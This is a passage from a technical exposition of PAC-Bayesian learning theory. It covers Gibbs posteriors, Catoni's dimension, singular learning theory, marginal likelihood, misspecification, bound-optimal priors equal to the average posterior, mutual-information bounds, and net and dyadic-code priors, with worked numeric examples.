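| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.069 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | 0.0007 | 0.254 | 0.0085 |

The Hoeffding version gets worse again at λ = 1,000 because the term λ/(8n) grows with λ even when the training error is zero. Catoni's version keeps improving as λ grows, and tends to 0.0074. This depends on one rule making no training errors. If even the best rule made some, Catoni's bound would rise to 1 as λ went to infinity.

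### Energy, temperature and free energy

The subtitle of Catoni's monograph is "The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning". In statistical mechanics, a Gibbs distribution gives each state of a system of particles a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). In Catoni's version the states are rules, the energy of a rule is its empirical risk, and the temperature is 1/λ. Physicists call Z the partition function and −(1/λ) ln Z the free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy. Here the KL divergence from the prior replaces the negative entropy. The ground state, which is the state of lowest energy, corresponds to the rules with the fewest training errors.

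As λ goes to zero (infinite temperature), G approaches the prior, and the free energy approaches the prior's average training error. As λ goes to infinity (zero temperature), G concentrates on the rules with the lowest training error (the ground state), weighting them in the same proportions as the prior. The free energy falls to that lowest training error, and the divergence KL(G,π) rises to ln(1/π(best)), where π(best) is the total prior weight of those rules.

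The temperatures in between are connected by an integral. Let m(γ) be the average training error under the Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature γ. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to λ is m(λ), and therefore

−ln Z = ∫₀^λ m(γ) dγ and KL(G,π) = ∫₀^λ [m(γ) − m(λ)] dγ.

If we plot m against γ, the divergence is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final height. In the two-rule example, the curve falls from 0.25 towards zero, and the area approaches ln 2. The slope of the curve is minus the variance of the training error under the Gibbs posterior, so the curve never rises. Physicists call a closely related second derivative the specific heat. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, identifies the specific heat with the singular fluctuation, a quantity whose statistical meaning had been unclear.

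### Catoni's dimension, and where the logarithm comes from

The free energy gives a number once the data are in. To find out how quickly the Gibbs posterior approaches the best rule available, Catoni replaces r with the true risk R. Let M(β) be the average true risk under the prior reweighted by exp(−βR), and let R\* be the lowest true risk in the model, leaving aside sets of rules with prior weight zero. For a margin η ≥ 0, Catoni defines the dimension of the model under the prior as

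d = the supremum over β ≥ 0 of β[M(β) − R\* − η].

Equivalently, d is the smallest number for which M(β) ≤ R\* + η + d/β at every β. A low dimension means the average risk drops quickly towards the best value as the temperature falls. Catoni shows that d is at most ln(1/π(R ≤ R\* + η)), so it is always finite for a positive margin. In typical parametric models, it is also finite for η = 0.

Suppose a rule labels a picture "sea bass" when its brightness exceeds a threshold t. If brightness is uniform between 0 and 1, the correct threshold is 1/2, and the prior is uniform over t, then R(t) = |t − 1/2|, the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, and d = 1 with no margin. If the excess risk instead grows with the square of the distance from the best setting of p parameters, β[M(β) − R\*] tends to p/2 for large β. So the dimension resembles a parameter count, though it also depends on the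 prior and the shape of the risk.

The rate takes three steps. First, the bound in expectation says that the Gibbs posterior's average true risk is at most Φ⁻¹ of its expected free energy. Second, the free energy is a minimum over posteriors, so it is at most ν(r) + KL(ν,π)/λ for any distribution ν chosen without the data. The expectation of this expression is ν(R) + KL(ν,π)/λ, and the best ν brings it down to −(1/λ) ln π[exp(−λR)], which equals (1/λ)∫₀^λ M(β) dβ. Third, the definition of d limits M(β) to R\* + η + d/β. This is useless for small β, where one uses M(β) ≤ 1 instead. Below β = d the excess adds at most d to the integral, and from d to λ it adds at most d ln(λ/d). For λ ≥ d the result is

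E[G(R)] ≤ Φ⁻¹( R\* + η + (d/λ) ln(eλ/d) ).

This is Catoni's Corollary 1.2.5 for the Gibbs posterior. For any other posterior ρ, the bound also includes the expected value of KL(ρ,G)/λ inside the brackets.

When η = 0, a λ proportional to n gives a rate of order (d/n) ln(n/d) if the best rule never errs. If it does err, Φ⁻¹ adds roughly λR\*(1 − R\*)/(2n), and balancing this against the complexity term gives an excess risk of order √(d ln(n/d)/n). For d = 5, n = 1,000 and R\* = 0, the bound is 0.038 at λ = 3,000. The factor ln(eλ/d) is then 7.4, and without it the bound would be about 0.005.

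The logarithm arises because the integral starts at infinite temperature, where the prior covers the whole model, including the bad rules. Each time β grows by a factor of e, the integral increases by up to d. Catoni removes the logarithm by starting from a prior that already favours low true risk.

The empirical dimension is defined the same way, with r in place of R, but needs no margin because r takes only finitely many values, so a positive share of the prior attains the minimum. In the two-rule example the empirical dimension is 0.28, below the general limit of ln(1/π(best)) = 0.69. Catoni's Corollary 1.2.9 gives a high-probability bound with this dimension in place of d. The free energy is the better choice when it can be computed. At λ = 100 the free energy is 0.007, while the upper limit on it derived from the dimension is 0.019.

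### Models with flat directions

Halving the number of parameters gives the wrong dimension when many parameter settings compute the same rule. Suppose a model with parameters u and v always predicts uv, and the correct prediction is zero. The excess squared error is (uv)², which is zero along both axes. For a regular model with two parameters, β[M(β) − R\*] would tend to p/2 = 1, but here it tends to 1/2. Neural networks have many flat directions of this sort.

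Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to calculate the real log canonical threshold, here written τ, which is at most p/2. For log loss, Watanabe showed that −ln Z exceeds its value at the best parameter by about τ ln n as n grows, with a smaller correction in ln ln n. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard formula for comparing models, corresponds to τ = p/2 and can therefore overpenalise singular models. In Catoni's terms, τ is the low-temperature limit of β[M(β) − R\*], so his dimension with zero margin is never below it.

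Watanabe's results are asymptotic. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, turned them into a bound for finite samples. They assume that the excess loss has light tails and a variance that shrinks in proportion to its mean. This lets them apply PAC-Bayesian inequalities in both directions, from true risk to empirical risk and back, until only the true risk remains in the integral. With λ = ωn and ω small enough, the result is that with probability at least 1−δ,

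G(R) − R\* ≤ 2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [τ ln n + ln(2/δ) + C],

where L comes from the variance assumption and C does not depend on n.

For a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), τ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If two inputs, three hidden units and one output are enough, that network has 13 parameters and τ is at most 6.5, even if the learner trains a network with a million parameters. In matrix completion, the learner fills in the missing entries of a table by writing it as a product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 × 20 table of true rank 2 and an assumed rank of up to 10, the paper's formula gives τ = 1,090, compared with 5,100 for half the number of parameters.

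These thresholds are more informative about rates than about actual guarantees. In regression with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, Wang and Yang's constants give L = 36. At ω = 1/36, the factor in front of the bracket is 144/n. For the small ReLU network with n = 10,000, the τ ln n term alone contributes 0.86, nearly as much as the noise variance. The constant C can also be large. In matrix completion, their estimate of C grows faster than the number of parameters, so the advantage of a small τ may not appear until n is enormous. The ReLU result also assumes that some network of the chosen architecture computes the true function exactly, which is implausible for most real data.

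### Log loss and the marginal likelihood

Suppose each rule returns probabilities instead of labels, and its loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. The likelihood of a rule is the product of these probabilities over the sample, which is exp(−n r(h)). The Gibbs posterior at λ = n is therefore the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

The partition function Z also becomes the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed labels, averaged over the prior. In *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) conclude that, among competing models, the one with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest PAC-Bayesian bound. They credit earlier versions of this observation to Tong Zhang and Peter Grünwald.

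Bayesians often choose models by marginal likelihood, and defend this as a form of Occam's razor. For example, suppose model A assumes that a coin is fair, while model B spreads its prior evenly over heads probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. After six heads in ten tosses, −ln Z is 6.9 for A and 8.0 for B, so the simpler model is preferred. After nine heads it is still 6.9 for A but 4.3 for B. In PAC-Bayesian terms, −ln Z is the sum of misfit and divergence. B's divergence increases as its posterior moves weight away from the prior, and B fits better than A by enough to outweigh this only when the data are lopsided.

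The Bayesian procedure thus has a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. The guarantee requires independent examples and, in the simplest version, a log loss bounded within an interval [a,b]. This means no rule may give a very small probability to a label that occurs. Germain and colleagues extend the result to some unbounded losses, including linear regression with Gaussian noise, but the bound then contains constants that depend on the unknown distribution.

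Another difficulty is that λ = n is too large to give a tight bound. Suppose the log loss lies between 0 and 2 nats and the posterior's average training loss is 0.69. The bound then doesn't fall below 1.16, however large n becomes. Germain and colleagues point out that λ = √n makes the bound converge to the true risk. But the minimiser is then a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/√n, and its partition function is no longer the marginal likelihood.

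The ranking of models also depends on which bound one minimises. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) notes that the marginal likelihood contains the KL divergence itself, while McAllester's bound contains its square root. For example, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and losses between 0 and 1, one model might have an average training loss of 0.200 and a divergence of 10 nats, and another 0.190 and 18 nats. The second model is better by the marginal likelihood (0.208 against 0.210), but the first is better by McAllester's bound (0.297 against 0.306).

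### When the model is wrong

The most serious gap is that the bound limits the average log loss of rules drawn from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian usually averages the rules' probabilities and predicts with the result. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of this averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss, so the bound holds for it too. But minimising the average log loss can be a bad way to minimise the loss of the averaged prediction.

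Suppose a coin is fair and the model has only two rules, which give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each rule has an expected log loss of 1.20 nats, so averaging their losses under any posterior also gives 1.20. An even mixture of their predictions gives heads the correct probability, 0.5, and has an expected log loss of 0.69. The Bayesian posterior won't stay near that mixture, because each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of the first rule by 9. A surplus of ten heads, which is common in 1,000 tosses, puts the odds at more than three billion to one, so the learner becomes almost certain of a rule that is badly wrong.

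Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, proved that a posterior that minimises the average log loss also minimises the loss of the averaged prediction if and only if no mixture of rules beats the best single rule. This condition holds when the model contains the true distribution, but often fails otherwise. Grünwald's Safe Bayesian method, a well-known response to wrong models, is designed to make the posterior concentrate on the best single rule. Masegosa argues that this concentration damages the predictions.

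His remedy is a second-order version of Jensen's inequality, which subtracts a term for how much the rules' probabilities vary under the posterior. In the coin example this term is 0.10 for the even mixture and zero for a single rule, so minimising the new expression favours the mixture. The expression is still loose, at 1.10 against a true loss of 0.69. The corresponding PAC-Bayesian bound contains a term that depends on the unknown distribution but not on the posterior. One can therefore minimise the bound in training, but cannot calculate its value to certify the result.

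### How cold is too cold?

Wrong models can also make a Bayesian learner overfit when the aim is simply to make few classification errors. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, studied a rule that minimises

n·H(ρ(r)) + T·KL(ρ,π),

where H is the binary entropy, the average number of bits needed to record whether each answer was right. The weight T plays the part of a temperature. Up to a factor that depends on the training error, the minimiser is a Gibbs posterior with λ = n/T. At T = 1 the rule amounts to Bayesian inference under the assumption that every label has the same chance of being flipped, with that chance estimated from the data.

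Suppose a posterior has true risk R\* and a divergence of at most 10 bits from the prior. If T is fixed at 1, the learner's error can still converge to 1 − 2^(−H(R\*)) in the worst case, even with unlimited data. For R\* = 0.1, this limit is 0.28. With the same R\*, it rises to 0.48 at T = 0.5 and approaches 1 as T goes to zero. Any fixed T leaves some excess error, so T has to grow with n to guarantee that the error falls to R\*. It must grow more slowly than n/ln n, and the best choice is about √n. This corresponds to an inverse temperature λ of order √n, the same order that Catoni's formula gives for a nearly optimal λ when the training error doesn't vanish. If T grows faster than n, the learner ignores the data.

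A Bayesian could get the same effect by changing the prior on the noise level with the sample size, but Zhu and colleagues show that no fixed prior on the noise level would work. Their lower bounds also apply to the full Bayesian posterior, but it is an open question whether their upper bounds do.

These are worst cases, and on easy data a much colder posterior can work well. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, gives a bound for a single rule h drawn from the Gibbs posterior that accounts for both possibilities. With probability at least 1−δ,

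kl(r(h),R(h)) ≤ [A + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where A is the minimum over s of λs + ln(1/π(r ≤ r(h) + s)). For losses between 0 and 1, s = 1 gives A ≤ λ, whatever the data. That is good enough when λ is much smaller than n. Above n it can't be, because it holds equally for random labels, which a rich model can fit at low temperatures. There the second part of A takes over, and the bound depends on how much prior weight lies on rules that fit about as well as h. All such rules count, including those far from h in parameter space. At zero temperature A is at most ln(1/π(best)).

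This offers some support for the idea that "flat" minima, where a large region of parameters has a low training error, generalise well. A common objection is that rescaling the parameters can make any flat minimum narrow without changing the rule it computes. Maurer replies that rescaling also changes the prior, so the prior weight of the region stays the same.

This prior weight can be tiny. Maurer considers a task like classifying MNIST's handwritten digits, with 10,000 examples, a test error of 1% and λ = 100,000. A gap of that size requires a prior weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, on rules with a training error below 0.1%. This is a modest requirement in theory, but nobody could estimate such a weight by drawing rules from the prior and counting the good ones.

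Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, get round the counting problem with the area formula. They train at a series of increasing values of λ and add up the average training errors. To approximate the Gibbs posterior they use Langevin methods, which add random noise to each gradient step. (According to Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, also ends up close to a tempered Bayesian posterior under reasonable settings.)

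One experiment used 8,000 MNIST examples to train networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. With the true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by λ = 500 and to 0.1 by λ = 1,000. With random labels, it did not reach 0.1 until about λ = 64,000. The area under the random-label curve was therefore much larger, and the bound correctly stayed above one half. Two networks that both fit their training data well at low temperature can thus have very different guarantees because their training errors differed at high temperature.

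On the full ten-digit task, a convolutional network had a test error of 1.8% and a calculated bound of 20%, but the Langevin samples are too inaccurate for a rigorous result. Even under generous assumptions, a safe step size would be around 10⁻⁷, far too small to be practical. In the two-class experiments, Maurer and colleagues instead multiplied the area by a factor chosen so that the bound for random labels equalled one half. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST, which lowered the bound. They assume that the same correction works for the true labels, but can justify this only in a simplified linear setting. The resulting values exceeded the test error in every case they tried, but they are estimates without the 1−δ guarantee of a PAC-Bayesian bound.

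## The prior that minimises the bound is the average posterior

For a fixed prior, the Gibbs posterior gives the smallest linear bound. Catoni also asked which prior gives the smallest bound for a fixed learner, meaning any procedure that turns each possible sample into a posterior ρ. The best prior is the average of ρ over samples. The proof is short, but its premises limit how the result can be used.

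### The argument

The first premise is Catoni's bound in expectation, Theorem 1.2.1 of the monograph. For any λ > 0 and any prior π that doesn't depend on the sample,

E[ρ(R)] ≤ Φ⁻¹( E[ρ(r)] + E[KL(ρ,π)]/λ ),

where the expectations are over samples. The second premise is that the learner stays the same whichever prior we put into the bound. E[ρ(r)] is then the same for every π, and since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the best prior is the one with the smallest E[KL(ρ,π)].

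Write ρ̄ for the average posterior E[ρ]. This is the distribution of the rule we end up with if we draw a fresh sample, run the learner on it, and draw a rule from the result. For every rule h,

ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) = ln(ρ(h)/ρ̄(h)) + ln(ρ̄(h)/π(h)).

Now average both sides, first under ρ and then over samples. The last logarithm is the same for every sample, so averaging it in these two steps amounts to averaging it under ρ̄. Hence

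E[KL(ρ,π)] = E[KL(ρ,ρ̄)] + KL(ρ̄,π).

The first term on the right doesn't contain π. The second is never negative and is zero only if π = ρ̄. So if the first term is finite, ρ̄ is the unique best prior, and any other prior adds exactly KL(ρ̄,π) nats. Catoni calls ρ̄ the bound-optimal prior, and we can call KL(ρ̄,π) the mismatch.

The first term is the mutual information between the sample and the rule, written I. It is usually defined as the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginals. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) instead defines it as the smallest value of E[KL(ρ,π)] over all priors, and the identity above shows the two definitions agree. Catoni treats mutual information as a measure of complexity. It is zero for a learner that ignores its data and grows as the choice of rule depends more strongly on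 the sample.

If the prior could depend on the sample, the best choice would be the posterior ρ itself, and the divergence would be zero. The bound doesn't allow this, because we must choose the prior before seeing the data. The average posterior is the best single prior across all samples, and the mutual information I is the expected divergence that remains because the same prior is used for every sample.

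### An example with 1,024 rules

Suppose there are 1,024 rules, and for each sample the learner puts all its posterior weight on one of them. It picks rule A for 90% of samples and rule B for 10%, so the average posterior gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. The table compares using this average posterior as the prior with using three other priors, for n = 1,000 and an average training error of 0.2.

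| Prior | Nats if A is picked | Nats if B is picked | Average | Bound in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over all 1,024 rules | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0.250 |
| Even over A and B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.215 |
| Average posterior | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0.325 | 0.210 |
| All weight on A | 0 | infinite | infinite | vacuous |

The mutual information is 0.325 nats, and the flat prior's mismatch accounts for the remaining 6.61. Most of the improvement comes from ruling out the 1,022 rules that the learner never picks. Getting the weights of A and B right matters much less, unless the prior gives B zero weight.

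Each bound in the table uses its own best λ, which is about 294 for the flat prior and 64 for the average posterior. If λ stayed at 294, the average posterior would lower the bound only to 0.225. We can choose λ freely here, without a grid, because E[ρ(r)] and E[KL(ρ,π)] are expectations, so they don't depend on the sample drawn.

If the learner picked each of the 1,024 rules equally often, the flat prior would be the average posterior, so no other prior could do better. The mutual information would then be 6.93 nats.

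### Averages and single samples

Catoni's theorem bounds the risk averaged over samples, but a user has only one sample. The average posterior ρ̄ doesn't depend on that sample, so it is also a valid prior for a bound that holds with probability 1−δ. If that bound is linear in the KL divergence, its expected value is again smallest when the prior is ρ̄.

This form of the result is older than Catoni's monograph. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) credits John Langford and Avrim Blum, who in 2003 looked for the prior that minimises the expected value of a high-probability bound. They worked with learners that make no training errors, for which the bound is linear in the divergence. According to van Erven, McAllester called ρ̄ "Langford's prior" at a 2013 workshop, because Langford had apparently noticed its optimality 13 years earlier. Catoni's argument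 also appears in *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, a preprint of the monograph. Alquier gave a version for other bounded losses in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2007).

A prior with the smallest expected bound can still give a worse bound than another prior on a particular sample. In the example, with δ = 0.01 and λ = 240, the average posterior gives a guarantee of 0.241 when the learner picks A and 0.250 when it picks B. The even prior over A and B gives 0.243 either way, so it is better on the one sample in ten where the learner picks B. With its own best λ, the flat prior gives 0.265. The improvement from 0.265 to 0.241 is smaller than the one in the table because the bound now also contains ln(1/δ) ≈ 4.6 nats, which does not depend on the prior.

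The optimal prior also depends on the form of the bound. McAllester's bound puts the divergence under a square root, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that in such cases ρ̄ minimises only an upper limit on the expected bound. The difference can be tiny. In the example, McAllester's bound has its smallest expected value when A has a weight of about 0.91 instead of 0.90. Changing the divergence can have a larger effect. Alquier describes a bound for losses with finite variance that uses the chi-square divergence, which is the average squared density ratio under the prior, minus 1. The prior that minimises the expected chi-square divergence is proportional to the square root of E[ρ²], which gives A a weight of 0.75 and B a weight of 0.25. B gets more weight because chi-square penalises the rare case with a large divergence more heavily.

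ρ̄ is optimal only among priors that do not depend on any of the sample. Dziugaite and colleagues show that learning the prior from part of the sample and computing the bound on the rest can give a tighter bound.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

Catoni's theorem shows that the average posterior is the best prior only in the sense that it gives the smallest bound for a fixed learner. It does not show that this prior leads to the lowest true risk once the learner uses it, or that it represents anyone's beliefs.

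In the 1,024-rule example, using the average posterior as the prior in the bound tightens the bound without changing the learner's predictions. Even the tightest possible bound can belong to a poor predictor. Suppose a learner ignores its data and always returns a rule C with a true risk of 0.5. Its average posterior puts all the weight on C, so the mutual information and the mismatch are both zero. As λ goes to zero, the bound approaches 0.5, the lowest valid bound on this learner's risk. But a Gibbs learner that adopted this prior would also always return C, even if another rule never erred. The average posterior favours whichever rules the learner tends to pick. Catoni says that it concentrates near the lowest true risk "in favourable situations", which requires a learner that already finds good rules.

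By the law of total probability, a prior that expresses a Bayesian's honest belief also equals an average posterior, but the average is over the samples the Bayesian expects. Suppose someone thinks that rules A and B are equally likely to be correct, and that the data will point to the correct one with probability 0.9. After seeing the data, their posterior is 0.9 for the rule the data point to and 0.1 for the other. Before seeing the data, they think it is equally likely to point to either rule, so their average posterior is (0.5, 0.5), the same as their prior.

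But suppose A is correct. The data then point to A in 90% of samples, and A's average posterior weight is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the bound-optimal prior is (0.82, 0.18). With the honest even prior, the expected divergence is 0.368 nats, of which 0.222 is mismatch. An honest prior minimises the expected divergence averaged over all the possibilities the person considers, while Catoni's prior minimises it for the one that is true. Someone who doesn't know which rule is correct can't honestly state Catoni's prior as a belief. McLatchie accordingly calls such priors "just a tool to tighten the bound".

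### Mutual-information bounds

Catoni calls ρ̄ "only an ideal choice", because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. A user who has trained on one sample has seen only one posterior ρ, and can't average over the other samples that might have been drawn. A flat prior gives a computable bound, but the bound then includes the mismatch between that prior and ρ̄.

The ideal prior is still useful for proving how fast a learner improves with more data, since a proof can refer to quantities that nobody can compute. Alquier (2025), in *PAC-Bayes bounds*, asks why the analysis of a Gibbs posterior should use the same prior and the same λ in the bound as in the learner. He keeps π and λ for the learner and introduces a second pair, Π and Λ, for the bound. The Hoeffding version in expectation is then

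E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r)] + E[KL(ρ,Π)]/Λ + Λ/(8n).

Choosing Π = ρ̄ turns the middle term into I/Λ. The best Λ is √(8nI), which gives

E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r)] + √( I/(2n) ).

In the example with 1,024 rules, this bound gives 0.213, slightly worse than the 0.210 from Catoni's exact version. Alquier credits this mutual-information bound to Daniel Russo and James Zou. In his view, the researchers who later improved it seem not to have known the PAC-Bayesian literature, although one of their results almost exactly matches a bound of Catoni's. Raef Bassily, Shay Moran and colleagues made the connection explicit in *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), where one proof that such learners generalise takes a standard PAC-Bayesian bound and sets the prior to the distribution of the learner's output.

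The brightness-threshold rules from the previous section, where the correct threshold is 1/2, show what the second prior can achieve. The posterior here is uniform over all thresholds that fit the sample perfectly, which makes it the Gibbs posterior at zero temperature under a flat prior. These thresholds fill the gap between the sample brightnesses closest to 1/2 on either side. The posterior's divergence from the flat prior is minus the logarithm of the gap's width. This divergence averages about ln n − 0.42, which is 6.5 nats for n = 1,000 and 13.4 nats for n = 1,000,000.

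The gap always contains 1/2 and its width averages about 2/n, so the average posterior is concentrated within a few multiples of 1/n of the correct threshold. The mutual information is only about 0.9 nats, however large n is. All the growth with ln n comes from the mismatch between this narrow distribution and the flat prior. For n = 1,000, as λ grows, Catoni's bound tends to 0.0065 with the flat prior and 0.0009 with the average posterior. The actual average risk is 0.0007.

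Alquier's slides give the general result for Gibbs posteriors. If the prior puts weight at least (ε/C)^d on rules within ε of the lowest risk, for some constant C and all small ε, then the mutual-information bound on the excess risk is of order √(d/n), without the usual logarithm. In *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024), El Mahdi Khribch and Alquier apply the same idea to tempered posteriors, for which an earlier bound was of order d ln(n)/n.

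Even the best prior can give a useless bound. Suppose the learner returns a single threshold, equal to the brightness of the dimmest sea bass in the sample. This brightness varies continuously from sample to sample, so any prior gives zero weight to almost every threshold the learner could return. The divergence is therefore infinite for every prior, including ρ̄, even though the learner predicts well.

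Peter Grünwald, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou got round this problem in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021). They consider drawing n pairs of examples and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training sample. The prior may depend on all 2n examples, but not on the coins. With the best such prior, the expected divergence is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the learned rule reveals about the coins once the 2n examples are known. For the single-threshold learner with n = 1,000, there are at most 2,000 possible outputs once the examples are known, so the conditional mutual information is at most ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats instead of infinity. Alquier reports that bounds of this type are small for any set of rules with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs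 that the rules can label in every possible way. Ordinary mutual-information bounds can fail for such sets of rules.

### Giving the new prior to the learner

So far, the prior in the bound has changed while the learner has stayed the same. The learner could use the better prior too. Van Erven suggests computing the Gibbs posterior for the current prior, replacing the prior with the average of that posterior, and repeating. For a fixed λ, neither step can raise the expected value of ρ(r) + KL(ρ,π)/λ. He wonders whether the procedure has a stable point and, if so, whether there is only one.

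Many priors are stable, meaning that they equal the average of their posteriors. Every prior that puts all its weight on a single rule is stable, even if that rule is the worst one. Reweighting such a prior by exp(−λr) changes nothing, so every posterior equals the prior.

A starting prior that gives some weight to every rule can do better. Suppose A has a true risk of 0.20, B has a true risk of 0.25, and their errors are independent. Take n = 1,000 and λ = 20, and start with equal weight on each rule. Replacing the prior with the average posterior lowers the weight on B from 0.5 to 0.275. Repeating this step lowers it to 0.128, 0.054 and 0.022, and then on towards zero, while Catoni's bound in expectation falls from 0.220 towards 0.202.

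To see where the joint optimum lies, put the Gibbs posterior into the sum for each prior. What remains to minimise is

−(1/λ) E[ ln π[exp(−λr)] ],

which is a convex function of π. Start with all the weight on the best rule, A, and move a little of it to another rule h. This lowers the expression only if E[exp(λ(r(A) − r(h)))] is greater than 1. For 0–1 losses, that happens only if

λ > n ln(p/q),

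where p is the probability that h errs on an example and A does not, and q is the probability that A errs and h does not. In the example p = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and q = 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, so the limit is 1,000 × ln(4/3) ≈ 288. For any smaller λ, the best prior and the best posterior both put all their weight on A.

With prior and posterior both fixed on A, the divergence is zero, so a small λ no longer makes the penalty large and only brings Φ⁻¹ closer to the identity. The bound is 0.208 at λ = 100 and 0.201 at λ = 10, and approaches 0.200, the true risk of A, as λ goes to zero. No learner can have an average risk below that of the best rule, so no valid bound on the average risk can go lower. Jointly optimising the prior, the posterior and λ therefore leads to a learner that ignores the sample and always returns the best rule. Choosing the prior this way requires already knowing which rule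 is best.

Each round of the calculation uses the true distribution to average the posterior over samples. With a single sample, each round would instead replace the prior by the posterior itself. After k rounds this would give the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature kλ. As k grows, that posterior concentrates on the rules with the fewest training errors, and the apparent divergence between each prior and the next posterior falls to zero. With the 1,000 coin-tossing rules and ten pictures, this would usually produce a rule with no training errors and no apparent penalty, but a true risk of one half.

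Catoni avoids both problems by keeping the learner's flat prior and changing only the prior in the bound. He uses the flat prior reweighted by exp(−βR) there instead of ρ̄.

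## Priors fixed in advance: nets, codes and compressibility

The average posterior and the prior reweighted by exp(−βR) both depend on the unknown distribution, so a user who wants to compute a bound directly needs a prior that works tolerably well whatever the distribution is.

Catoni has a second criterion for choosing a prior that suits this situation. It concerns the quantity that sets his upper limit on the Gibbs posterior's expected true risk,

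−(1/λ) ln π[exp(−λR)],

which is never below R\*, the lowest risk in the model. Catoni wants a prior that brings it as close to R\* as possible "in all circumstances". To see what this requires, let A be the set of rules with true risk at most R\* + s. The prior average of exp(−λR) is at least π(A) exp(−λ(R\* + s)), so

−(1/λ) ln π[exp(−λR)] ≤ R\* + s + ln(1/π(A))/λ.

A good prior therefore puts a reasonable amount of weight near every rule that might turn out to be the best.

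### Ever finer nets

Let D(h,h′) be the probability that two rules give different labels to a new input. Their true risks can't differ by more than this. A 2⁻ᵏ-net is a finite list of rules such that every rule in the model is within distance 2⁻ᵏ of some rule on the list. Let Nₖ be the length of the shortest such list, and let πₖ be the uniform distribution over it. Catoni's prior mixes these distributions over all k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

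π = Σ πₖ / (k(k+1)).

Whichever rule is best, the k-th net contains a rule within 2⁻ᵏ of it, with prior weight at least 1/(k(k+1)Nₖ). Hence, for every k,

−(1/λ) ln π[exp(−λR)] ≤ R\* + 2⁻ᵏ + [ln Nₖ + ln(k(k+1))]/λ.

Nobody has to choose k, because the inequality holds for whichever k makes the right-hand side smallest.

If brightness is uniform between 0 and 1 in the threshold example, the distance between two thresholds is the gap between them, and 2ᵏ⁻¹ evenly spaced thresholds form a 2⁻ᵏ-net. With λ = 1,000, the best k is 10, and the right-hand side exceeds R\* by 0.012. A flat prior over thresholds reduces this excess to 0.006, but it depends on how the rules are parametrised. If all the brightnesses fell in an interval one millionth wide, with the correct threshold in the middle, the flat prior would put nearly all its weight on thresholds outside the interval, and its excess would rise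 to 0.020. The net's excess would stay at 0.012 because D depends only on the labels that the rules give.

With p parameters, Nₖ typically grows like 2ᵖᵏ. The best k is then near log₂(λ/p), and the excess is of order (p/λ) ln(λ/p), so nets don't remove the logarithm that Catoni found for flat priors. Nets also require knowing the distribution of the inputs, or at least an upper limit on D, so Catoni calls the choice meaningful "at least theoretically".

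### The cost of one coded parameter

His other construction needs no knowledge of the inputs. It puts all its weight on dyadic numbers, which have finitely many binary digits. Each one has the form

x = ±2ᵐ(1 + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + … + bⱼ/2ʲ),

where m sets the order of magnitude, j is the number of digits after the leading 1, and each b is 0 or 1. The prior weight of this code is

1 / [3(|m|+1)(|m|+2)(j+1)(j+2)2ʲ].

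These weights sum to 1 over all signs, magnitudes, precisions and digits. The weight of a rule with several parameters is the product of the parameters' weights, so its negative log weight, in nats, is the sum of theirs.

For example, 0.8125 = 2⁻¹(1 + 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8), so m = −1 and j = 3. Its weight is 1/2,880, which gives a code length of ln 2,880 ≈ 8.0 nats. The sign and order of magnitude account for 2.9 nats, the number of binary digits for 3.0, and the digits themselves for 2.1. With ten digits instead of three, the code length would be 14.7 nats.

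Suppose a rule has ten parameters of this size, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a training error of 0.2. Catoni's bound, with the best λ fixed in advance, is 0.39 at three digits per parameter and 0.46 at ten. Rounding from ten digits to three improves the bound unless it adds more than about 64 errors on the sample.

A flat prior on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a similar result. The numbers whose binary digits start with 0.1101 fill an interval of width 1/16, and a uniform posterior on that interval has a divergence of ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats. Coding the number 0.8125 takes 5.2 nats more, but the code covers the whole real line and gives a single rule instead of a random one.

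### Is this just a union bound?

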